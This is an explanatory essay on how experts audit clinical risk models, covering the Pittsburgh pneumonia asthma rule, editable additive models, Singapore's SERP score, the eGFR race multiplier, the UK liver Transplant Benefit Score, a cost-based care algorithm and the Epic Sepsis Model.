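The model that made asthma look protective came from a project in Pittsburgh in the 1990s. The researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home, which would cost less and usually be more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of these patients had died. Clinical experts chose 46 inputs, including age, breathing rate, blood tests and a history of asthma. The team built the models on 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352.

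One of the eight methods was a program that searches the records for if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example: if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk. On one of the project's datasets, the program also produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Neither of these papers prints the asthma rule, but Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, described it two decades later with a new team in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

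The asthma rule was true of the records because, according to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Ordinary testing could not have revealed the danger of using the rule for triage, because a model that uses it scores well on test records in which these patients also received intensive care. Cooper and colleagues had no records of patients treated at home, so they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption fails for asthma. The doctors suspected a problem because the rule contradicted what they knew about the disease.

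The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues report that the networks' AUROC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on these records, and 0.86 against 0.77 on another pneumonia dataset. The researchers reasoned that the networks must contain the asthma pattern too. They could have repaired it, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else might need repair. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might rate pregnancy as protective and nobody would know. The team chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had the same fault, but in a single negative weight that they could set to zero or make positive.

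The story is good evidence that doctors can spot a dangerous pattern when they can read it. But Cooper and colleagues report between 90 and 427 rules in each set, with a weighted vote to settle conflicts, so a doctor could understand any one rule and still miss a bad one among 200. The explanation for the pattern is also less certain than the pattern itself. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), which Caruana co-wrote, says only that researchers suspect earlier care was the reason. The doctors learned where to look by reading the rule, but they would need to compare the treatment of patients with and without asthma to confirm the cause.

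Doctors could also read another decision parameter in the rule program, the penalty for each kind of mistake. When Ambrosino and colleagues set the two penalties equal, the program was right 89.9% of the time, but it classed 98.9% of the test patients as low-risk, including 422 who died. When they made the penalty for a wrong "low risk" 30 times the penalty for a wrong "high risk", it classed only 34.9% as low-risk, and 15 of those 1,521 patients died. Overall accuracy fell to 44.6%, but the clinicians preferred this version because they wanted no more than about 1% of the low-risk group to die. Anyone can dispute the figure of 30 without knowing statistics, because it sets how many unnecessary admissions are acceptable to avoid sending home one patient who will die.

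### Curves that experts can edit

A regression with one weight for age assumes that each extra year adds the same amount to the log-odds. A generalised additive model drops this assumption and gives each input its own curve:

log-odds = intercept + curve for age + curve for temperature + ...

An expert finds the patient's age on the horizontal axis of the age graph and reads its contribution to the log-odds from the vertical axis. In the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built from the same 14,199 records, the curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, rises steeply after 66 and reaches 0.35 at 86. The difference of 0.62 makes the odds 1.86 times as high at 86 as at 50. If the overall risk is 10% and the patient is average in every other way, the predicted risk is 7.8% at age 40 and 13.6% at 86.

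Some inputs change each other's effect on risk, which curves for single inputs cannot show. Caruana and colleagues therefore added 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs, each drawn as a coloured grid. The grid for age and cancer shows that cancer adds the most risk in the youngest adults, possibly because they had childhood cancers that doctors had not cured.

The asthma pattern appeared again, and the researchers also saw others in the curves that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape, which led the researchers to find that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. The database had recorded both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero. Someone who saw only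 a single weight for heart rate would have had little reason to suspect this.

Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy on these records. The table gives the AUROC for predicting death from pneumonia and for predicting return to hospital within 30 days, a task with far more data.

| Model | Pneumonia death | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
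| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees averaged) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The model adds its curves together, so an expert can redraw one without changing the others. Wang and colleagues built a tool, GAM Changer, for making such edits and used it on the pneumonia model with a physician. The age curve dropped sharply after 100, giving these patients the predicted risk of people 30 years younger. The drop could be chance, because few patients were that old, or the very old might be hardier. The team had no firm evidence that they were hardier and did not want to deny them care, so it levelled the curve. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. The team also flattened the asthma curve to zero, which gives asthma patients an average risk. It called this edit conservative because their true risk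 without intensive care may be higher than average.

A second model predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, using records of 26,564 patients. Its temperature curve dipped between 103 and 104 °F (about 39.4 to 40 °C). The physician thought doctors might have delayed treating children in this range to see whether fever medicine worked, and had the dip flattened so that these children would not look healthier than they were. A large hospital plans to adapt the edited model.

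Doctors can edit their mistakes into a model as easily as their knowledge. GAM Changer shows how each edit affects accuracy, but it measures accuracy on records with the same treatment patterns that the doctors are trying to correct. Removing the asthma effect can make the model look worse on those records even if the edit makes the model safer. Experts also disagree about what needs editing. When Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a loan model, five thought a lower score for applicants with very little debt made sense, but two of those five raised the score anyway. One participant worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted to the model.

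### A point score made by machine

The program AutoScore uses machine learning to choose a few inputs from a long list, then divides each input into ranges and converts regression weights into whole points. *Development and Assessment of an Interpretable Machine Learning Triage Tool* (Xie, Ong and colleagues, 2021) used AutoScore to create the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP) from 224,666 emergency admissions to Singapore General Hospital. SERP has three versions, which estimate the risk of death within 2, 7 and 30 days. The table gives the points for the 30-day version.

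| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | under 30: 0; 30–49: 8; 50–79: 14; 80 or over: 19 |
| Heart rate per minute | under 60: 1; 60–69: 0; 70–94: 2; 95–109: 6; 110 or over: 9 |
| Breaths per minute | under 16: 8; 16–19: 0; 20 or over: 6 |
| Systolic blood pressure | under 100: 8; 100–114: 5; 115–149: 2; 150 or over: 0 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | under 50: 3; 50–94: 0; 95 or over: 2 |
| Cancer | none: 0; local tumour, leukaemia or lymphoma: 6; metastatic: 14 |

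A nurse would probably question the row for breathing. A rate of 14 breaths a minute is normal and scores 0 on NEWS2. Here it gets 8 points, as many as a systolic pressure below 100 and more than a local tumour. The lowest range includes both this rate and a dangerous 6 breaths a minute. Breathing rates also varied very little in the training data (the average was 17.8, with a standard deviation of 1.6), so staff may have counted carefully only when a patient looked ill. An expert could find this row in a minute and test it on local records the same day. The age row is similarly odd, since a patient gains 6 points on turning 50 and none for the next 29 years.

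On 42,676 later admissions to the same hospital, the 30-day version had an AUROC of 0.823 for death within 30 days, compared with 0.711 for NEWS and 0.680 for Singapore's own triage scale. Much of this difference may come from age and cancer, which NEWS leaves out and which predict how long patients will live better than how soon they need a doctor. For death within two days, the AUROCs were closer, at 0.821 compared with 0.803 for NEWS, and the margins of error overlapped.

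The score has also worked outside Singapore. *An external validation study of the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP)* (2022) tested it on 285,523 visits to a hospital in South Korea. Its AUROC for death within 30 days was 0.803, compared with 0.729 for the Korean triage scale. The study covered all adult emergency patients, whereas the original data covered only admitted patients. *Inter hospital external validation of interpretable machine learning based triage score* (2024) rebuilt the score separately at three Korean hospitals and tested each version at the other two. The AUROC for death within two days was at least 0.899. Because the score was rebuilt, this result supports the method more than the particular points in the table.

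Xie and colleagues had said the most important unanswered question was whether SERP improves patients' outcomes. Answering it requires a prospective study, and both Korean studies used old records. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (2025) uses SERP as its case study of how much risk is reasonable when introducing an AI triage tool.

### The race coefficient in kidney function

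American laboratories use the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. The equation that many of them adopted after 2009 also used age and sex, and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black (an older equation used 1.212). Its developers had found that the measured kidney function of Black participants in their studies was better, on average, than that of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex.

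In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function, adjusted for body size, falls to 20 millilitres per minute or below. A non-Black patient with an estimate of 18 qualified, but a Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex did not, because the multiplier raised their estimate to 20.9. The Black patient qualified only once their estimate before multiplication fell to about 17.3. If their kidney function was declining by 2 units a year, they started building up waiting time 1.4 years later than they would have without the multiplier.

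Critics argued that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for any biological difference the multiplier captured. The usual justification, that Black people have more muscle, rested on weak evidence. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race. The US transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find Black patients who would have qualified earlier without them. By March 2024 more than 14,300 of these patients had been credited with extra waiting time, two years on average.

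Hospitals could make this correction because the multiplier was public and anyone could recalculate an old test result without it. But laboratories had used one multiplier or another for about two decades, so making it public was not enough to bring quick change.

Removing the weight also didn't eliminate the error. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, tested both versions against measured kidney function in 2021. The old equation overestimated the function of Black participants by a median of 3.7 units and that of others by 0.5. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. These statistics don't show which error is worse. For a Black patient who needs a transplant, an underestimate is less harmful, but it could also lead a doctor to prescribe too low a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear.

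### Why a sensible weight can mislead

A weight describes how an input is associated with the outcome in past records, given the other inputs in the model. It does not measure the effect of changing that input. The negative weight on asthma is no reason to think that asthma protects the lungs, and a positive weight on a drug may only mean that doctors give it to the sickest patients. Caruana and colleagues warn that people are tempted to make this mistake when a model is readable.

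Weights also depend on which other inputs are present. Suppose two blood markers have always risen and fallen together in a hospital's records. One model gives them weights of 1.0 and 0, and another −0.5 and 1.5.

| Patient | Marker 1 | Marker 2 | Score with (1.0, 0) | Score with (−0.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Very ill | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Very ill, on a new drug that lowers marker 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

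The two models agree on every patient in the old records, so no test on those records can show which is better. A doctor would object to the second because it makes marker 1 look protective. When the markers differ, as in the last row, the models disagree completely. The doctor's objection is useful here, though the first model would fail just as badly for patients taking a drug that lowers marker 1. Both pairs of weights are arbitrary, chosen from infinitely many pairs that add up to 1.

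The same problem makes it risky to remove a suspicious input and retrain the model. If developers removed the asthma input, some of its effect could move to chronic lung disease or wheezing, where it would be harder to recognise. Setting the asthma weight to zero without retraining prevents this, but does not correct any of the effect that the other inputs already carry.

Real markers are rarely perfectly correlated, but very different models can still be about equally accurate. The Pittsburgh models had between 10 and more than 600 parameters (not counting a method that stored every training record), yet Cooper and colleagues found that their error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. They calculated that reliably showing a difference between logistic regression and the other models would take between 27,419 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the comparison.

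The models often misjudged different patients, however. Five models each ranked patients by their predicted chance of survival. Of the patients who died, 53 were in the top 40% of at least one ranking, but only 7 were in the top 40% of all five, and 21 were in the top 40% of just one. The models' error rates would have given a hospital little reason to prefer one over another, but its choice could have determined which of these 53 patients it sent home.

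### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that if many different models are about equally accurate, at least one is probably simple enough to read, and developers should look for it. In one of her examples, from criminal justice, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as a secret commercial score.

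Rudin also argues that explaining a black box with a second program does not make it safe. The explanation must be wrong for some patients, because if it always matched the black box, the hospital could use the explanation instead. She proposes not using a black box for high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. A milder version of her proposal would require anyone who sells a black box to report the accuracy of a readable alternative.

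The main objection is that readable models sometimes perform worse. Rudin's claim concerns records whose inputs already have a meaning, such as age or blood pressure. Readable models are much harder to build for scans or free text. Even with ordinary records, a good readable model may exist that nobody has found. On the other pneumonia dataset, the neural network had an AUROC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77, so out of every 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the regression would rank 23 the wrong way round and the network 14. An additive model might have closed this gap, but the method that Caruana's team used did not exist at the time.

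Two members of the Pittsburgh project have since emphasized different goals. Gregory Cooper, in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), stresses the importance of the highest possible predictive performance. Caruana (2017) told an audience that even with data on a million patients and an AUROC of 0.95, a model is unsafe until a human expert can understand and edit it. Cooper's position is stronger when the test records resemble the patients the model will rank. But if treatment has shaped the records, as it did with asthma, a higher AUROC may only mean that the model reproduces the effects of treatment more faithfully, which strengthens Caruana's position.

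Models also become harder to read as they grow. The additive model for predicting hospital readmission was as accurate as boosted trees, but it had 4,456 curves and grids. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients. This explains those three predictions fairly well, but a list of what raises a patient's risk would leave out a weight like the one on asthma, which is harmful because it lowers the predicted risk.

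## What can published weights still conceal?

The Pittsburgh doctors could object to the asthma rule because it mentioned asthma. The formula that ranks British patients for a donor liver also has public weights, but none is for having cancer. Even so, for about three years it ranked most cancer patients too low to be offered a liver.

The formula is the Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, introduced it on 20 March 2018. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). Software now ranks named patients on a single national list.

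### How the score works

The score is a subtraction:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Both predictions cover only the next five years. They come from Cox regressions, which resemble logistic regression but predict how long something takes to happen. Each input has a hazard ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the rate of dying at any moment. A ratio above 1 means a higher risk of death, and a ratio of 1 means no effect. The weight is the natural logarithm of this ratio. The model also needs a baseline, the chance that a reference patient is still alive after a given time.

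chance of being alive = (baseline chance)^(product of the patient's hazard ratios)

If the reference patient has an 80% chance of surviving a year, a patient with twice the hazard has a chance of 0.8², or 64%. Repeating this calculation for every point in the five years gives a curve, and the area under it is the expected survival. This is 5 years for a patient who is certain to survive the whole period, and 2.5 years for one whose chance of survival falls steadily from 100% to zero.

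The original score used 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 about the patient and 6 about the donor. They include the patient's age, type of liver disease and blood results, and the donor's age and cause of death.

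Other rules determine which patients the score compares. Super-urgent patients and several other groups come first. The score applies only to livers from donors who died by brain-stem criteria, and only to patients whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's. For each such liver, the software has a 90% chance of using the score and a 10% chance of instead offering the liver by waiting time to patients with unusual complications that the score does not cover.

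### What the printed table leaves out

The policy's only appendix covers combined liver and kidney transplants and contains no weights. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a technical paper for the committee that oversees the scheme, gives the weights. The table below shows some of its hazard ratios for patients without cancer, in the version that a working group recommended.

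| Input | Death or removal while waiting | Death or graft failure after transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Age, per year | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Age squared | 1.00 | not used |
| Creatinine (logarithm) | 61.58 | 0.72 |
| Bilirubin (logarithm) | 2.45 | not used |
| In hospital when assessed | 0.55 | 1.20 |
| Kidney support | 0.94 | 1.26 |
| Previous abdominal surgery | not used | 1.22 |
| Split liver | not used | 1.30 |

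"Removal" means that the patient became too ill for a transplant.

A doctor can immediately spot a problem with the ratio of 0.55 for patients ill enough to be in hospital. It means the model predicts that they are safer without a transplant than outpatients with the same results, raising a 60% chance of survival on the list to 76%. The second column lowers their predicted survival after a transplant, for example from 85% to 82%. Both changes reduce their score.

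The pattern may have the same kind of cause as the asthma rule. Livers used to go to the sickest patients, so those patients left the waiting list before they could die on it. The statisticians adjusted for this, but the adjustment depends on another model, which estimates who receives a transplant. The margin of error is also wide, and the ratio of 0.55 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.97.

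Age is much harder to read. The table gives the ratio for age squared as 1.00, but the model applies it once for every unit of age squared, so a small rounding error compounds. A 60-year-old's hazard includes 30 more factors of 0.87, the ratio for age, than a 30-year-old's, and 2,700 more factors of the ratio for age squared. If that ratio is 1.001 before rounding, the 60-year-old's hazard is less than a quarter of the 30-year-old's. If it is 1.002, the 60-year-old's hazard is more than three times as high. Both values round to 1.00, so the table does not show whether older patients are in more danger.

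Some inputs also change each other's effect. In the recommended model for cancer patients on the waiting list, bilirubin, which builds up in the blood when the liver fails, has a hazard ratio of 3,747 for each unit of log bilirubin. But the model multiplies that ratio by 0.94 for each unit of blood sodium. At an ordinary sodium level of 138, the combined ratio is about 0.73, though it could be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.5 because 0.94 is a rounded figure. NHS Blood and Transplant warns readers not to interpret such ratios on their own.

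The table also seems to contain a mistake. In the fuller version of the same model, creatinine has a ratio of 2.49 and bilirubin 62.85, nearly the reverse of the figures above. The terms for bilirubin's interactions with sodium and liver disease are nearly the same in both versions, so someone probably swapped the creatinine and bilirubin rows. An expert who copied the figures into a spreadsheet would calculate that doubling a patient's creatinine multiplies the hazard by 17, when the factor should be about 1.9.

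Even a corrected and unrounded table would not be enough to calculate anyone's score, because the paper gives the baselines only as graphs.

### Why nobody could see a weight for cancer

Attia, Rowe, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, tested the score on simulated patients. When they added cancer to a patient and left everything else the same, the patient became less likely to receive an offer. Adding cancer increased the model's prediction of how long the patient would live without a transplant, so the transplant appeared to bring less benefit.

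The cause was hard to find in the weights because the score uses separate models for patients with and without cancer. Each model's dataset contains only one of these groups, so neither model can have a weight for cancer. An invented example applies both models to the same patient.

| | Model for patients without cancer | Model for patients with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline chance of surviving two years | 60% | 80% |
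| Hazard ratio for this patient's blood results | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Predicted chance of surviving two years | 46% | 64% |

Adding a cancer diagnosis increases the predicted survival from 46% to 64%, because the two models have different baselines. A doctor who read the hazard ratios would not notice this, since poor blood results raise the hazard in both models and raise it more for cancer patients.

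The baselines have some basis in fact. Doctors often put cancer patients on the list because of a tumour, while the rest of the liver still works fairly well. In the data behind the original models, the median bilirubin was 21 in cancer patients and 57 in the others. Cancer patients as a group could therefore survive longer on the list without cancer protecting anyone. In *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023), surgeons and liver specialists defended the score on similar grounds. According to a reader's summary of their letter, they pointed out that young cancer patients have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This explains why a cancer patient might reasonably wait longer, but not why adding a tumour should improve the outlook of a patient whose liver is already failing.

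The year assigned to new patients, a decision parameter that few people would think to check, made the difference larger. Survival on the list varied from year to year, so the models included the year each patient joined. New patients had no year in the data, and the designers assigned them the earliest one, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. In the model for patients without cancer, 2006 was the most dangerous year, with almost five times the hazard of 2009. In the cancer model, 2009 was one of the safer years, with well under half the hazard of 2011.

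Statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant measured the effect by running a working copy of the score on real records, and they report the results in a companion paper, also called *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021). They simulated 14 versions of the scheme using records of 1,194 patients on the list in 2018–19 and 559 donors. About 21% of the patients had liver cancer. The table shows four of the versions, each of which allocated 556 livers.

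| Version | Livers that went to cancer patients | Deaths and removals | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the scheme in force | 26 | 49 | 4,086 |
| 3: the same, with cancer patients assigned to 2011 | 104 | 50 | 3,778 |
| 8: later baseline for patients without cancer, no year for cancer patients | 131 | 52 | 3,659 |
| 14: the recommended version | 82 | 48 | 3,886 |

Versions 1 and 3 have the same weights for blood results, age and tumours, but changing the assumed year for cancer patients from 2009 to 2011 quadrupled the number of livers they received. Raising the intercept of a single regression doesn't change how patients rank, but when two groups have separate models, raising one model's baseline moves one group past the other.

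The working group also had to decide how many livers cancer patients should receive. It rejected versions that ranked them first for less than 10% of donors, because they made up 21% of the list, and it rejected version 8 for giving them too much priority. The recommended version produces about 5% fewer patient-years than the original. The working group accepted this loss to make access fairer, a choice that nobody could infer from the weights.

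A single model for patients with and without liver cancer would make the comparison between the two groups easier to check. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* describes a benefit score of this kind. Doctors could see how much a tumour adds to the hazard, but that weight would still depend on which patients hospitals had put on the transplant list.

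### The five-year cap

The Transplant Benefit Score often favours older patients over younger ones because it counts no year after the fifth. If a 28-year-old and a 62-year-old are competing for the same liver, for example, the score ignores the later years, when the 28-year-old has more to gain.

| | 28-year-old | 62-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived in the next five without a transplant | 3.5 | 1.5 |
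| Years lived in the next five with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| **Score** | **1.0** | **2.8** |
| Total further years without a transplant | 6 | 1.6 |
| Total further years with a transplant | 35 | 11 |
| **Total years gained** | **29** | **9.4** |

The older patient ranks first, although the younger one would gain about three times as many years of life. The order would be the same even if every weight in both models were exactly right, because the target variable is survival within five years.

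Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a patient group raised this objection in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The group did not need the weights to raise it, because it knew the target. The developers had chosen five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. One could defend a cap on other grounds, for instance that without one the young would nearly always outrank the old, but that would be a decision about fairness, which patients would be entitled to debate.

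The cap also undermines the idea of measuring benefit. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so with the cap, most have an expected survival of around 4.5 years with one. Because this number is nearly the same for everyone, expected survival without a transplant largely determines the ranking. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon patients would die without a transplant, which is what the older system was meant to do. The developers' own statistics support this view, since the recommended models of survival after a transplant have a concordance (a measure similar to the AUROC) of only 0.60.

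In November 2023 the Financial Times reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She had discovered by accident that a score would determine her place on the list. Her liver doctors knew little about the score and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service how it worked, staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand. She eventually found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, who co-wrote the 2023 letter on cancer, and his team. She used it to see how the score treated younger patients.

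A 2024 modelling study examined the effect of age more systematically. The researchers used the ages and blood results of patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit between 2002 and 2023 to model how the score would rank them, and compared this with the formulas used in other regions. They reported that the scheme had redirected livers from younger to older patients. Narayanan and colleagues read the study as confirming a severe bias against the young.

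The 2021 simulations had already shown a shift from younger to older recipients. In reality, 91 patients aged 17 to 39 received a liver from the 559 donors. In the simulated results for the recommended version, the number fell to 78, while the number aged 60 or over rose from 213 to 252. The working group noticed the change and attributed it to fairer treatment of cancer patients, who are older on average, but did not discuss the cap.

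### The defence and the corrections

Defenders of the score say that it saves lives. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation, run before the score's launch, that compared ranking patients by need, by survival after a transplant and by benefit. Ranking by benefit led to fewer deaths on the waiting list and the most life-years. According to the 2024 study, short-term deaths on the list fell after the change, and death rates became more equal across age groups. This matters for the argument about age because some of the livers that moved to older patients went to people who would otherwise have died sooner.

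The long-term record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports that between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Survival a year after transplant did not change significantly. The pandemic disrupted several of these years, and the scheme introduced the score together with a national list, which alone would have helped very ill patients in regions with few donors. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the one it replaced, but suspect that the reason is a better estimate of need or the national list.

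Prasad and colleagues also argue that while livers are scarce, any change to the ranking helps one patient by harming another. The simulations support this, since most of the extra livers for cancer patients would otherwise have gone to people with two other kinds of liver disease. This is a reason to look closely at who loses from a change, but not a reason to prefer the existing ranking over any other.

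A liver specialist, Palak Trivedi, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant disputed that the score shut out younger adults. A spokesperson said that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver because the score identified them as the patients who would benefit most, and another 285 had received one by other routes. These figures disprove the claim that younger patients could never score high enough, but judging whether the score treats them fairly would require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they had to become before they received an offer.

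NHS Blood and Transplant has corrected the score twice. Its monitoring committee had noticed, by counting offers, that few cancer patients were receiving them (NHS Blood and Transplant, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, 2020). The working group formed after a meeting in November 2019, and the new estimates came into use on 4 October 2022, about four and a half years after the scheme began and five months before the letter by Attia and colleagues appeared.

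The working group's recommended version replaced the old baselines with ones derived from published research and data from other registries. Few patients wait more than two years, so the British records could not support a five-year prediction. For cancer patients, the new baseline came from a study of people who seemed suitable for a transplant but never received one.

The same re-estimation worsened the problem with hospital patients. Their hazard ratio on the list was 0.98 in the original model, which had almost no effect, and 0.55 in the new estimate. On 23 May 2023, NHS Blood and Transplant set the weight for inpatient status to zero after two of its committees discussed it. Readable weights make this kind of repair easy, but the new ratio had been in print since November 2021, almost a year before the new estimates came into use.

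The five-year cap remains, and the summary of the 2025 review makes no recommendation about it or about younger patients. The allocation policy in force since 3 October 2025 still uses the score and lists inpatient status among its inputs. The policy's explanation of the score says that the software calculates to five decimal places, but does not mention that both predictions stop after five years.

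### An American score that predicted cost

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an even more consequential choice of target in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American hospitals and insurers used a commercial program to find patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program ranked patients by their predicted medical costs for the coming year. At the hospital in the study, anyone in the top 3% was automatically identified for the extra help.

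Outsiders rarely get to examine such a program closely. Here the researchers had the scores, the insurance data the program used to calculate them, and the target variable. They could also link each score to medical records showing how ill the patient was. The main comparison covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally accurately for Black and White patients. But among patients at the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, a difference of about $1,800 a year in this hospital, partly because Black patients have more difficulty getting care. A program that ranks patients by predicted cost therefore underestimates Black patients' need.

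The researchers calculated that if Black and White patients had to be equally ill to qualify, the share of Black patients in the automatic group would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same inputs with different targets. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-scoring 3% of patients when the target was cost, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. Working with the manufacturer on a national dataset of 3.7 million patients, they found that a target combining health and cost reduced Black patients' excess illness, compared with White patients at the same score, by 84%.

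Unlike the race multiplier in the kidney equation, this problem would probably not have been visible in the weights. A weight that raised the score of patients with expensive past treatment would have looked reasonable, and it would have been correct for predicting cost. To find the problem, a doctor would have had to ask what the program was predicting and compare that with how ill the patients were.

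### What experts need besides the weights

Most public descriptions of a triage algorithm list its inputs, but Narayanan and colleagues argue that the target variable often matters more for fairness. They also argue that removing sensitive inputs such as age usually fails to improve fairness and can worsen it. The liver score, for example, would still give no credit for a sixth year of survival if age were removed as an input.

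With a working copy, experts can run a counterfactual test by changing one detail of a patient's record, holding the rest fixed and seeing whether the output changes. Attia and colleagues found the effect of cancer this way, although neither model had a weight for it. Meredith could use the online calculator without statistical training because she only needed to know how the score treated patients like her.

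Some of these tests simulate patients who are rare in practice. Few cancer patients on the British list have very poor blood results, for example, so the model's prediction for them rests on little evidence. Experts therefore need to know how many real patients resemble the simulated one. A simulation of the whole list avoids this problem by using real records, but its results can still differ from what happened. Version 1 was supposed to reproduce the scheme in force, but it produced 49 deaths and removals when there were actually 61, and gave cancer patients 26 livers when they actually received 66. The 14 versions ranged from 42 to 52 deaths and removals, so they differed by at most 10, which is less than version 1's error of 12.

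A working copy is also of limited help to experts who judge its results by the same target the algorithm uses. When NHS Blood and Transplant added up patient-years in its simulations, it estimated survival after a transplant with the same five-year model. A 28-year-old who might live for another 35 years therefore counted for about as much as a 62-year-old who might live for 11, so no version of the algorithm could score lower for passing over younger patients.

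For the liver score, NHS Blood and Transplant could publish the unrounded weights, the baselines as numbers, the rule for assigning new patients to a year, and a few invented patients with their correct scores. Anyone who rebuilt the score could then check it against those patients, which would have revealed the swapped rows on the first attempt. Experts would also need a plain statement of the target variable and why it was chosen, so they could test the score against other targets, such as total years of life or severity of illness.

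## What can experts establish when the parameters are undisclosed?

Outsiders had most of the weights of the British liver score and still missed some of its faults. Researchers studying the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning score used in hundreds of American hospitals, have mostly had to work without the weights, so they have compared its scores with what happened to patients.

Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives. Epic Systems, whose record software many American hospitals use, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model uses each patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, so that staff know whom to check first. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. The original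 version is a logistic regression, so a doctor who had the weights could read them like those of the Pittsburgh pneumonia regression.

### The Michigan validation

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital with the patients' later records. Sepsis occurred in 7% of their 38,455 hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic, its developer, had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

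At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model alerted on 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. In 1,000 hospitalisations, about 70 patients would have sepsis and 180 would trigger an alert, but only about 23 of those 180 would have sepsis. Staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

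Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

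The threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. Changing the threshold could not have changed the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. The 183 patients were about 7% of those with sepsis. Identifying them may be worthwhile, but it would have required alerts on nearly a fifth of the hospital's patients.

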